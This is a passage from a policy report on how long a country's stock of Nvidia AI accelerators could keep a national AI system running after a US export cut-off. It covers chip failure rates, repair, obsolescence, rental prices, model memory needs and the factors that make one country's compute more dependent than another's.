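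Newer chips are not more reliable in every respect. *Leto* cites a study in which H100s had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as A100s, possibly because they have more memory. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM has reported hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. These rates may look much higher than Meta's because IBM was counting servers rather than GPUs. If each server had eight GPUs and each failure was one dead GPU, the rate would be 3% to 7.5% of GPUs a year.

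#### Training suffers more than inference

Interruptions matter most for large training runs, where one faulty GPU usually stops all the others. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes and need about 10 minutes to restart, leaving 44% of the time for useful work. They raised this to 80% with a method that lets unaffected groups of GPUs keep working. For inference, an operator can run many separate copies of a model and send requests to the ones that work, so a country short of spares could keep serving models long after large training runs had become impractical.

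### Why the Titan supercomputer may mislead

The Titan supercomputer ran 18,688 Nvidia GPUs at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from 2012 to 2019. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020) covers more than 100,000 GPU-years, an unusually complete record of a fleet's working life. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites an average of about 2.8 years before failure for Titan's GPUs, with later units lasting longer, and uses a failure rate of 0.3 a year.

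Much of the trouble with Titan's GPUs came from silver sulphide corroding a resistor on their circuit boards, which began to cause failures in 2016, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*. The laboratory had already reworked the mechanical assembly twice, and then had to rework the boards. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) separates the GPUs installed before 2016 from the later ones and warns that pooling the two batches would be misleading. Few of the later GPUs failed, but they were in use for three and a half years at most.

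A short average is also hard to reconcile with the number of GPUs that never failed. Min and colleagues count 4,220 failures among the 19,319 GPUs in the older batch. The other 15,099, or 78%, had no recorded failure of the two kinds they studied. An average over only the GPUs that failed would leave out the longest-lived ones. Excluding the few failures in the later batch, 4,220 failures in 100,000 GPU-years is only about 0.04 failures per GPU per year.

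That low figure may be too optimistic. More than 30,000 GPUs passed through Titan's 18,688 positions, so staff must have removed thousands that had no recorded failure. Some of those might have failed soon afterwards if they had stayed in use.

Heat also affected how long GPUs lasted. Cold air entered at the bottom of Titan's cabinets, and *SSH-Net* (2026) confirms that GPUs in the top third were less likely to survive than those in the bottom third. The laboratory's job scheduling also affected failures, because busier GPUs ran hotter. *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (Clark, Min and colleagues, 2025) therefore models a GPU's physical position and its place in the network separately.

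In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke looks only at the GPUs in the well-cooled bottom third. More than 95% of them survived three years. After six years, survival was above 90% in the best positions and above 60% in the worst. He is responding to a popular claim that AI chips last "three years at the most", which he traces to an anonymous Google employee whom an investor quoted online.

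Some of Goedecke's other evidence is weaker. He reports that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. He also reports that Google has eight-year-old AI chips in constant use. Both companies can get spares, so a server Amazon has never retired may contain several replacement GPUs. Goedecke also mentions an academic who claimed online to have lost less than 20% of a GPU cluster in six years. That would mean a failure rate below 0.04 a year, but it is one person's recollection.

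Titan's record could also overstate the reliability of modern chips. Its GPUs drew about 235 watts each, while an H100 can draw 700, and they had far less memory that could fail. But unlike newer chips, they could not replace faulty memory rows with spare ones. A rate of 0.3 is still useful as a bad case, because Titan shows that a cheap component can ruin thousands of GPUs several years after delivery. A country that had bought all its accelerators from one production batch would be especially vulnerable to such a defect.

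### What would happen to 10,000 chips

Suppose a country has 10,000 working accelerators and can get no more. If every working chip has the same constant chance of failing, the number that fail in a short period is proportional to the number still working. The share still working after *t* years is then e^(−λt), where λ is the annual failure rate.

The table uses three values of λ. The lowest, 0.03, is close to the newer Meta figure. The middle one, 0.09, comes from counting each of the 220 GPU and memory interruptions in the Llama 3 run as a dead chip. The highest, 0.3, comes from the pessimistic reading of the Titan data.

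| Annual failure rate (λ) | Working after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 3 years if technicians repair half the failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 9,700 | 9,100 | 8,600 | 9,600 |
| 0.09 | 9,100 | 7,600 | 6,400 | 8,700 |
| 0.3 | 7,400 | 4,100 | 2,200 | 6,400 |

At a failure rate of 0.09 per year, about 76% of the chips still work after three years, and it takes nearly eight years for half of them to fail. At 0.3, only 41% work after three years, and half fail in a little over two. A government facing the higher rate would have to settle a dispute with Washington fairly quickly, while one facing the lower rate could probably wait for the next American presidential election.

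Repairing half the failed chips halves λ, because only the other half are lost permanently. Repairs help more when failures are common. Over three years, they save about 2,300 chips if λ would be 0.3 without them, compared with about 400 if it would be 0.03.

Spares delay the decline. A full fleet of *N* chips loses λ*N* a year, so a stock of spares equal to a share *s* of the fleet keeps it at full size for about *s*/λ years. For example, 1,000 spares for 10,000 chips (*s* = 0.1) would last a little over three years if λ is 0.03, 13 months if it is 0.09 and four months if it is 0.3. If technicians could also repair half the failed chips, the spares would last twice as long.

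These results depend on several assumptions:

- The failure rate stays constant. On Titan, many failures came at around three and a half years, so a real fleet might do better than the formula at first and then decline much faster.
- Chips fail independently. A shared defect, a coolant leak or a power surge could destroy many at once.
- Everything else keeps working. The calculation ignores switches, pumps and power supplies, which the operator would need to buy elsewhere.
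- The operator uses every surviving chip. In practice it would have to move good modules out of half-broken servers, and some would sit idle.
- Spares do not deteriorate in storage, and they fit the equipment that fails.

The operator can also influence λ. It could extend the chips' life by improving the cooling and running them at lower power, which would make them somewhat slower. Little published evidence exists on how much longer modern accelerators would last as a result, though the Titan results suggest that cooler chips do last longer.

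### Independent repair in China

In July 2025, around a dozen small companies in China offered to repair Nvidia accelerators without Nvidia's help, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). Two of them, in Shenzhen, said they mostly repaired H100s, which the US government had never allowed Nvidia to sell in China, along with A100s and other chips. Nvidia cannot provide warranty service for restricted products in China. Industry sources said many of the chips had been running continuously for years and failure rates were high, according to The Decoder's *Reuters says at least a dozen Shenzhen firms repair banned Nvidia H100*.

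One company was handling up to 500 AI chips a month, or up to 6,000 a year, according to Thubron's *China sees surge in Nvidia AI chip repair businesses despite export bans*. At an annual failure rate of 9%, a fleet of about 67,000 accelerators would produce that many failures, so one workshop of this size could matter to a medium-sized country. But the reports do not give the success rate of repairs or the lifespan of a repaired chip.

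Repairs cost as much as $2,400 per GPU, according to Wccftech's *Booming China NVIDIA AI GPU Repair Shops Charge As Much As $2,400*. This is probably less than a tenth of the price of a new H100, so repair would make sense even for buyers who could get new chips.

Other countries might struggle to copy this because Shenzhen has an enormous electronics industry, with experienced technicians and plenty of second-hand components. A Gulf state could send its broken accelerators there, but the shipment might need an American licence, and sending them to China would worry American officials more than almost anything else the operator could do with them.

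### Aircraft without spare parts

Two fleets of American or European aircraft have flown for years after their makers stopped supplying them. Russian airlines fly one of them. They had several hundred Western jets when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The United States and the European Union then banned exports of aircraft parts to Russia, and Boeing and Airbus ended their support. In April 2022 BIS also issued temporary denial orders against Aeroflot and other Russian airlines, and it could use the same kind of order against a data centre.

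The airlines kept flying by buying parts through intermediaries in other countries, stripping some aircraft to repair others and finding new workshops. By 2024 they were carrying roughly as many passengers as in 2021, although maintenance had become more expensive and some aircraft no longer flew. Many people had expected most of the jets to stop flying within a year or two.

Iran's case has lasted much longer. Before the 1979 revolution, Iran had bought 79 F-14 fighters from the United States, along with many F-4s and F-5s. Washington cut off supplies after Iranian militants took American diplomats hostage that November. Iran still used the aircraft throughout its war with Iraq from 1980 to 1988, with parts it had stored, smuggled in, made locally or taken from grounded aircraft. A small number of F-14s were still flying more than forty years after the embargo began, though outside estimates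 of how many could fly have varied widely.

Spare parts would be easier to find for common chips than for rare ones, as they were for aircraft. Thousands of Boeing 737s and Airbus A320s fly around the world, so Russian buyers had many possible sources of parts. Iran was the only foreign country ever to buy the F-14, and after the US Navy retired its own, the Pentagon shredded many of them to keep the parts out of Iranian hands. Common accelerators such as the H100 are much more like the airliners, because data centres in dozens of countries own them and will sell many as newer models arrive. A country with a rare or custom chip would be in a position more like Iran's.

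A data centre can also tolerate faulty equipment more easily than an airline can. A bad engine part can kill everyone on board, while an operator can switch off a bad accelerator and send its work to another. But workshops can machine many aircraft parts, whereas only a few advanced factories can make a replacement GPU processor. Aircraft also stay useful for longer. Iran's F-14s could still fight Iraqi jets after nine years of embargo, while an accelerator might work perfectly after nine years but be too slow for the models people wanted to run.

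## When would ageing chips become too little to run a national AI system?

Most accelerators become too slow for the work people want before they break. A country that runs an open-weight model on its own chips for its hospitals and ministries might run short of computing power within a year of a cut-off, or manage for most of a decade. That depends mostly on how fast demand grows and how much spare capacity the country had.

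### Failure, depreciation and obsolescence

People who argue about how long an AI chip lasts often mean different things by "lasts". A chip fails when it stops working. It depreciates as accountants spread its price over its expected years of use. It becomes obsolete when it still works but newer chips, larger models or growing demand have overtaken it.

Obsolescence usually comes before failure. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, looks at when cloud companies retired older Nvidia chips. Google shut down its last P100s in September 2026, about nine years after the chip's launch. Microsoft retired the V100 after eight years, and both companies dropped the K80 after about seven. None of these chips went because they had stopped working. (Zeoli also cites records in which operators permanently replaced less than 1% of their A100s and H100s a year, which is better than any of the failure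 rates assumed for the 10,000-chip fleet.)

Nvidia can also make a chip obsolete by ending software support. In August 2025 it released a version of CUDA, its programming system, that no longer works on the V100, eight years after that chip's launch. If Nvidia treats the H100 the same way, support will end around 2030. As with withheld driver updates, the difficulty would be in running new models.

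### The dispute over five- and six-year book lives

A chip's book life is the number of years over which its owner spreads the cost. In an example from *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026), spreading the cost of a $40,000 chip over eight years instead of four cuts the annual expense from $10,000 to $5,000. This raises reported profits, although the chip itself hasn't changed.

Between 2020 and 2024, the large technology companies lengthened the period over which they depreciate their servers. The National Law Review reports that in 2025 Amazon shortened this period for some servers, while Meta lengthened its own again. Amazon cut its estimate from six years to five because AI technology was changing faster, according to the Chinese journalist 李 in *AI支出热潮是否正在埋下“贬值定时炸弹”？*, and Amazon did not say that its servers were breaking sooner.

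The investor Michael Burry thinks these lives are still far too long. He says chips are really replaced every two to three years, and estimates that the largest companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Nvidia replies that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years because they have seen how long the chips stay in use. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, also finds the companies' estimates reasonable, but criticises other parts of the accounting.

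Fortune (2026) reports a more careful version of Burry's case from a writer named Brightman. He counts a chip as obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its running costs, yearly depreciation and the cost of the money tied up in it. He argues that AI hardware lasts about three years by that test.

That test suits an investor deciding whether to buy chips, but not a government that has just lost its supply. The government has already paid for its chips and can't replace them, so it should keep running each one for as long as the answers are worth more than the electricity, space and staff, regardless of the chip's book value. A chip with a book value of zero can still serve a hospital, and one with three years left on the books may be too slow for the model the hospital now wants.

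### What 2026 rental prices show

Rental prices are better evidence of usefulness, because customers pay them to get work done now. In the summer of 2023 an H100 cost more than $8 an hour to rent, according to Zeoli. The price of a one-year contract was down to $1.70 an hour by October 2025 but rose to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), although most people in the market had expected it to keep falling as newer chips arrived. Some customers renewed old H100 contracts at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier.

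Amazon rented out the A100 for $4.10 an hour in 2020, and by September 2026 the rental price was between $1.02 and $1.58. Zeoli estimates that keeping one running costs about $0.40 an hour, nearly all of it for data centre space. Renting out a six-year-old chip therefore still brought in around three times its running costs. In August 2026, the cloud company CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s that lasts until 2029.

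These prices are not a forecast. 정 (2026) reports in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that renting an H100 cost $3.28 an hour in early September, up 22% in a month, because companies unable to get newer chips had turned to older ones. Prices also depend on how they are measured. In mid-October, an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

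By late November the shortage seemed to be easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of new servers. H100 rents were still up nearly 60% on the year, which some analysts attributed to tighter credit, according to 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026). If the surplus continues, old chips will become cheaper in every country that can buy new ones.

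Ageing chips would become more valuable in a country that couldn't replace them, because nothing else could do their work. That value would come from scarcity, so it would not mean the country had enough chips to run a national AI system.

### The memory that one copy of a model needs

Whether a fleet is large enough depends on the model. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is one of the most capable open-weight models. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them stored at 4 bits each. At exactly 4 bits throughout, the parameters would take

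2.8 trillion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1,400 GB.

An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so one copy would need at least 18 of them. It would need eight chips with 192 GB each.

The real requirement is higher, because the published files take 1,560 GB, according to the cloud company Spheron. The 4-bit format adds a scaling factor for every 32 parameters, and SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* describes a configuration that keeps some parts of the model, including its attention layers, at higher precision. Holding 1,560 GB takes at least 20 H100s, and eight 192 GB chips, with 1,536 GB in total, fall just short.

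In practice, operators use whole servers of eight chips. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, gives a minimum for that model of 16 Nvidia B200 chips or eight of the newer B300s, which have 288 GB of memory each.

According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, K3 activates 104 billion parameters, a small part of its total, for each token (a piece of text averaging about three quarters of a word). This saves a lot of arithmetic but no memory, because the next token may need different parameters.

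The system also needs memory for users' context, the text the model has to keep track of in each conversation. Most of K3's layers keep a record of fixed size, but 24 of its 93 layers store data for every token. Based on the dimensions SemiAnalysis lists, a 64,000-token conversation should take roughly 1 GB. A thousand such conversations would need about two thirds as much memory as the model itself.

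Models can outgrow chips quickly. An earlier Kimi model, K2.6, took about 555 GB, according to Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6 REAM-25%*, so eight H100s could hold it. K3 would probably need 24, or three full servers. Even if no chips failed, an operator with 10,000 H100s could run 1,250 copies of K2.6 but only about 400 of K3.

### From copies to users

*Kimi-K3* reports how many sessions several NVIDIA systems can handle at once. NVIDIA's test imitates an AI agent working through long coding tasks, with about 64,000 tokens of input and 400 of output at each step. The target speed is 50 tokens a second for each user. The last column scales the results to a fleet of 10,000 chips.

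| Chip | Speculative decoding | Chips per copy | Sessions per copy | Sessions on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | No | 32 | 4 | 1,250 |
| GB200 | No | 16 | 7 | 4,400 |
| GB200 | Yes | 16 | 14 | 8,750 |
| GB300 | Yes | 8 | 18 | 22,500 |

The GB300 handles 18 times as many sessions per chip as the H200, partly because of speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. Without this technique, the GB200 still outperforms the H200 by a factor of 3.5. The H200 system also missed the speed target, at about 40 tokens a second.

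If one in 20 people with access has a session running at the busiest time of day, 10,000 GB300s could serve 450,000 people, while 10,000 H200s could serve only 25,000. The H200s would be enough for a few ministries, but not for a country's office workers.

The same number of chips can handle more requests when the work is simpler. The American cloud company Lambda ran one copy of K3 on 16 B200s, with 32 requests at a time, each with about 8,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output. Each answer took nearly four minutes, at nine tokens a second. At that rate, 10,000 B200s could complete almost 8 million requests a day if they were never idle. A health service that summarises patient notes overnight could use most of this capacity, but a service for people waiting at their desks would leave much of it unused at night.

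SemiAnalysis publishes much larger numbers. In its *Running Kimi K3 on B200*, each chip handles 3,976 tokens a second when users get 50 tokens a second each. That total includes the tokens that users send, which in agent work vastly outnumber the tokens in the answers, so dividing 3,976 by 50 to get about 80 users per chip overstates how many users a chip can serve.

#### Why newer chips pull so far ahead

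Memory has improved more slowly than speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the memory of Nvidia's best data-centre chips, and the rate at which they can read it, double only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. On that trend, after three years the best new chips would have a little under twice the memory of the chips in a frozen fleet, but more than four times their speed.

The gap in serving a large model can be wider than either figure. Chips from 2024 onwards have circuits that calculate directly with 4-bit numbers, while the H100 and H200 have to convert them first. Newer systems also link more chips at high speed. For another large model, DeepSeek-R1, vLLM (2026) measured 10 to 20 times as much output from the B300 series as from the H100's generation when the chips were both processing prompts and generating answers. Old chips therefore lag most on the newest and largest models, and a country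 that keeps an older, smaller model will notice much less difference.

### When demand outgrows a frozen fleet

Suppose demand starts at a share *u* of what the fleet can handle and is multiplied by *g* every year. Better software and models multiply the work that each chip can do by *e* every year. The fleet falls short after *t* years, where

t = ln(1/u) ÷ ln(g/e), as long as *g* is greater than *e*.

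The table assumes that the country was using half its capacity when the cut-off began (*u* = 0.5), and it ignores chip failures. Its fastest rate of demand growth, 2.5 times a year, matches the recent growth in the computing power of new chips worldwide, and would suit a country whose demand follows the world's.

| Growth in demand | No improvement in software or models | Each chip does 1.5 times as much work every year | Each chip does twice as much work every year |
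|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times a year | 21 months | No shortfall | No shortfall |
| 2 times a year | 12 months | 29 months | No shortfall |
| 2.5 times a year | 9 months | 16 months | 37 months |

How long ageing chips would be enough depends heavily on spare capacity and less on chip failures. A country already using 90% of its chips would run short in less than two months if demand doubled every year and nothing else improved. If 9% of the chips failed each year, the 29 months would fall to 22.

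Demand can grow quickly even if the number of users doesn't. SemiAnalysis attributes much of the 2026 shortage to software agents, which run many steps for each request. If a ministry's staff switch from asking single questions to handing over whole tasks, they may need many times as much computing power.

#### How far efficiency could delay the date

vLLM raised K3's speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens a second on the same 16 chips by adding speculative decoding. The benefit is smaller when a system is serving many users at once. In Nvidia's tests, the GB200 went from seven sessions per copy to 14, though the two tests also used different serving software. An operator can add speculative decoding only once, so doubling the work per chip every year would take a steady supply of new ideas.

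A country under a cut-off could still use most of those ideas, because developers often publish the code. Moonshot AI produced the first fast program for K3's unusual attention layers, and an independent programmer then rewrote it for the H100. But developers mostly write for the chips they expect to buy next, so they will probably write less for older ones each year.

The models can improve too. According to Spheron, Moonshot AI's K3.1 Pro needs the same 1,560 GB of memory as K3, its predecessor, so an operator could switch to it without adding more. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that demand for open-weight models keeps older GPUs useful. Ornn sells data on the GPU rental market, but Nvidia's H200 set-up for K3 supports that claim.

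Compression can fit a model onto fewer chips. A compressed version of K2.6 on Hugging Face merges some of the model's parts, shrinking it from about 555 GB to 422 GB so that it can run on four H200s. Its developer warns that the full model gives better answers.

The operator could also serve more users on the same chips by giving each of them slower responses. On B200s, cutting each user's speed from 50 tokens a second to 30 raises total output by 56%. If demand doubled every year, that would cover about eight months of growth. Thirty tokens a second is much faster than anyone reads, so people asking questions would hardly notice, but an agent working through hundreds of steps would take far longer to finish.

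### A shrinking share of the world's computing power

A country's AI chips can meet all of its needs even as their share of the world's computing power shrinks. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. If that continues, the total stock of computing power will grow at about the same rate, because most of the computing power in use at any time will come from recently sold chips.

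A frozen stock of chips would see its share of the world total halve every nine months, falling to a sixteenth of what it was after three years. In January 2026 the world had the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). A country with 50,000 H100s had about one three-hundredth of that. With its stock frozen, it would have one part in 4,800 by January 2029, or about one in 6,400 if 9% of its chips failed each year.

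The growth rate may not last. It was about sixfold in 2023, and the surplus of servers in November 2026 could slow new orders. If the stock only doubled every 18 months, the country's share would fall to a quarter of its starting level in three years, instead of a sixteenth.

How much ageing chips put a country at a disadvantage depends on what it uses them for. A hospital's system can summarise notes just as well after another country builds a larger data centre. But a cyber-defence agency is worse off when its opponents can use newer models, and a company selling AI services is worse off when its foreign rivals have cheaper computing power.

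### What a cut-off threatens, and when

**Keeping today's service** is easiest. The country runs the same model for the same number of people, so it loses capacity only as chips fail. If it needed only half its chips at the start and lost 9% of its remaining chips each year, it could continue for a little over seven years. Cloud companies retired the K80 and V100 at about that age, but other operators have shown that chips this old still work.

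**Serving growing demand** becomes difficult much sooner, typically after nine months to three years on the assumptions in the table. The first effects would probably be queues and usage limits. A government could keep its most important services going well past that point by giving hospitals priority over office workers, but it would have to deny other people a tool that their counterparts abroad use every day.

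**Retraining** uses chips that could otherwise serve users. Adapting an existing open-weight model to local laws or a local language may take only a small part of a fleet, but training a large model from scratch takes far more computing. The AI Diffusion Rule set its threshold for the most advanced models at 10^26 operations. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% of that rate, 10,000 H100s would take about nine and a half months to reach the threshold with every chip in use, or 19 months with half of them serving the public.

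Growing demand first uses up the spare capacity that makes retraining possible. A country that began with half its chips free could lose the ability to train large models before its users noticed any shortage. Better training methods would help for a while. Moonshot AI says that the design of its K3 model uses training computation about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2's.

A country could start falling behind the frontier from the day of the cut-off. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a country whose site matched the largest at the cut-off would have less than a third of the leader's capacity after one year, and about a thirty-fifth after three. Very few countries are close to that position now, so most would lose the chance to reach the frontier rather than a place they already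 hold there.

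## What makes one country's AI more dependent than another's?

Two countries that rely entirely on Nvidia accelerators can lose very different amounts in the same cut-off. A country that rents its chips from an American cloud company and relies on them to sort emergency calls could lose far more than one that owns its chips and uses them mainly to translate documents. In *Visions of Sovereign AI*, Mulani (2026) rates countries on autonomy (control over AI capabilities) and resilience (the ability to keep those capabilities going through a shock). Hardly any country can hope for autonomy in accelerators, but governments can do quite a lot to improve resilience.

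The table lists eight factors that affect how damaging a cut-off would be. Its chip costs are based on an assumed price of $40,000 per chip, because Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion.

| Factor | What makes a cut-off hurt more | What a government can do | Main price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Renting chips from a foreign cloud | Buy chips for the most important work | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
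| Operator | A foreign company runs the data centre | Use a domestic operator | Often lower performance |
| Growth | Most of the planned chips have yet to arrive | Buy earlier, or plan for less | Money tied up in ageing chips |
| Spares and repair | No stock, and only the vendor can fix faults | Buy spares and train technicians | $40 million for 1,000 chips |
| Software | Programs run on only one maker's chips | Require programs that run on two makers' chips | Engineers' time and some speed |
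| Models | A foreign developer hosts them | Store open-weight models and the means to run them | Usually a weaker model |
| Essential services | Hospitals or ministries can't work without AI | Keep manual procedures and test them | Staff and training |
| Second supplier | Every supplier answers to Washington | Buy some chips or computing elsewhere | Weaker chips and a new dependence |

### What the existing counts measure

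The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China in its *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), which covers computing, models and data sets. The first edition, in April 2026, had 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. About 70% of the projects had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those had an American one.

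The number of sovereign AI projects has grown quickly. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, though 40% of those countries have only one. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37%, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*.

That rise may not mean much, because a project can have only domestic partners and still run entirely on American chips. The index lists 11 partners for South Korea's A.X K1 model, all Korean, including a company that designs AI chips. SK Telecom trained the model on up to 1,536 Nvidia H200s. CNAS finds Nvidia GPUs in 45% of the infrastructure projects, and the true share is probably higher, since some entries don't list a chip. The spending totals are even less reliable, because they combine announced plans with money that governments have already spent.

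In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, the Oxford researchers Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu count data centres instead of projects. They ask how much AI computing a country has on its territory, which country's companies own it and which country's companies supply the chips. They looked at nine cloud providers with about 70% of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that these providers had accelerators in 132 "cloud regions", or clusters of large data centres, across 33 countries. Nine of those countries had only chips suited to inference.

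American companies ran 87 of the 132 cloud regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder. The European Union had 27 on its territory, so non-European companies must have run at least 21 of them. Most of the chips were Nvidia's. The count leaves out state supercomputers and small local clouds, so some countries look more dependent than they are.

### Who owns the chips and who runs them

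Building a national data centre to escape American clouds "only shifts exposure from one layer of the U.S. tech stack to another", as CNAS argues, but the shift is still useful because a country that owns its chips keeps them after a cut-off.

A country can own a data-centre building and still be dependent if an American company runs it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses public information on 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, worth about $360 billion. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total value. Among projects with a stated AI purpose, the American share was 56% by value. Domestic operators had 11% of the total value and 19% of the value of the AI projects.

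Richardson and colleagues use these figures to estimate how much of the world's computing power American law might reach. About 54% is in the United States, and American companies operate 48% of the remaining 46%:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76, or 76%.

That estimate counts every project without a known operator as non-American, and such projects make up 36% of the value. American companies operate about 75%, by value, of the projects with known operators, so if the other projects are similar, the estimate rises to nearly 90%. But the data set probably omits many Chinese data centres, and including them would lower the estimate. The data also end in the third quarter of 2024, before the largest Gulf projects.

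A government with legal power over a data centre's operator may not control the machines if they are in another country. If the US government ordered an American company to shut down a data centre in Jakarta, the Indonesian government could send in the police and keep the chips. It would then need people who knew how to run the data centre, and probably the passwords. A government that wants this option should have its own engineers working there from the start.

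American cloud companies sell "sovereign" services to worried governments. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, describe one from Microsoft in which customers keep their encryption keys outside Microsoft's cloud. This can stop Microsoft or an American court from reading a ministry's files, but it doesn't keep the ministry's models running if Microsoft suspends the account.

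Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight any order to suspend their European services in court. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that, by promising this, the companies admit that American law still applies to them. According to Tech Policy Press, the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act takes a stricter approach, with four tiers that require different degrees of European ownership and localisation depending on how sensitive the work is.

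### Planned growth, spares and repair

A country in the middle of a large AI expansion has more to lose if new chips are cut off than one that has finished building. Indonesia's second-largest telecoms company plans to increase its AI server capacity 25-fold by 2028, at a cost of about $5 billion, and Quartz reports that it can't do so without Nvidia chips. If the supply stopped before the first delivery, the company would have only 4% of its planned capacity. The November 2026 rule gave Washington a direct way to stop the expansion.

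The share of planned capacity already installed is a useful rough measure of exposure. A government can raise this share, and so reduce its exposure, by buying chips sooner or planning less capacity. Buying sooner is risky because chips lose value while they sit unused. H100 rents, for example, fell between 2023 and 2025.

Replacing failed chips costs less than keeping up with growing demand. A fleet of 10,000 chips with a 9% annual failure rate would need 1,000 spares, costing $40 million, to stay at full size for 13 months. Doubling the fleet would cost $400 million and would postpone a shortage by 29 months if demand doubled every year and each chip did 1.5 times as much work every year. It is probably better to install most of the extra chips than to store them, because running chips can cover both failures and growth.

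Repair would be cheaper still. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 chips would have about 900 failures a year, and repairing all of them at the highest price Chinese workshops charged in 2025 would cost around $2.2 million. Many of the failed chips would be beyond repair, however. Few countries have technicians who can do this work, so the main task is training people before they are needed.

### Software tied to one maker

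Nvidia now sells complete "AI factories", with chips, networking and software designed to work together. It can deliver some in as little as 90 days, and Meinhardt and colleagues found them in 25 countries. They are very attractive to governments with few engineers.

But switching to AMD or Intel would be costly, according to CIO Dive's account of the same research. After a cut-off, this would matter mostly once the country had found another supplier, because it would have to rewrite and test its programs before it could use the new chips.

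Governments can switch to another maker's chips faster if they use open-source programs that already run on several makers' chips and buy a small second system to practise on. France's Adastra2, with 112 AMD accelerators, cost €25 million. AMD is also American, so a machine like this wouldn't protect France if the US revoked its licences, but engineers who have moved their programs once will find the next move easier.

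### Open-weight models as a hedge

An open-weight model helps protect a country against an order like the one in June 2026, because nobody can take back the weights once a ministry has copied them.

Of the 25 model projects in the index that disclose what they are based on, 14 use Llama, from the American company Meta, but a cut-off would deprive those countries only of later versions. Chinese models are also spreading. CNAS finds Alibaba's Qwen in projects in five countries, including Egypt and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Kazakhstan, whose first supercomputer was delayed by American controls on Nvidia chips, built its national model with help from the Chinese company 01.AI.

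By June 2026, governments had 21 projects to train their own models from scratch. About two-thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. National models can still do particular jobs well. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, Switzerland's national model, and its version translates confidential documents better than one of Meta's Llama models.

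Woodward and Rogoyski support open-weight models as a hedge but see two weaknesses, one of them political. In July 2026, after reports that Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, a group representing 179 founders and companies wrote to the government to object. China could also stop its companies from publishing their best work. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies of the model files instead of relying on a website or hosting company.

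The other weakness is that a stored model needs hardware to run on. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 accelerators for K3, several times the minimum needed to run it. At $40,000 each, they would cost about $2.6 million. Almost any government could afford that, but an installation of that size could serve only a small number of heavy users.

### How much essential services rely on AI

None of the indexes measures what would happen to a country if its AI stopped working. A state with thousands of accelerators but no important services running on them could lose them all without much public harm, while a small state whose hospitals had replaced their medical typists with AI would have serious problems within a day.

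The risk grows as organisations forget how they worked before AI. Maintaining manual procedures means paying for staff and training that seem unnecessary in normal times, and ministers will be tempted to cut that spending. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend including the loss of foreign AI in national risk registers and in the continuity plans of companies that run critical infrastructure. For work that affects security, they want regular tests in which staff switch from the hosted model to a domestic one.

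Much of this work doesn't need the best model. In cyber defence, a weaker model can sort through logs, review code and help decide which security holes to fix first. Woodward and Rogoyski call a trailing capability "a floor, not parity" because it would be less useful against an attacker with a leading model.

### Finding a second supplier

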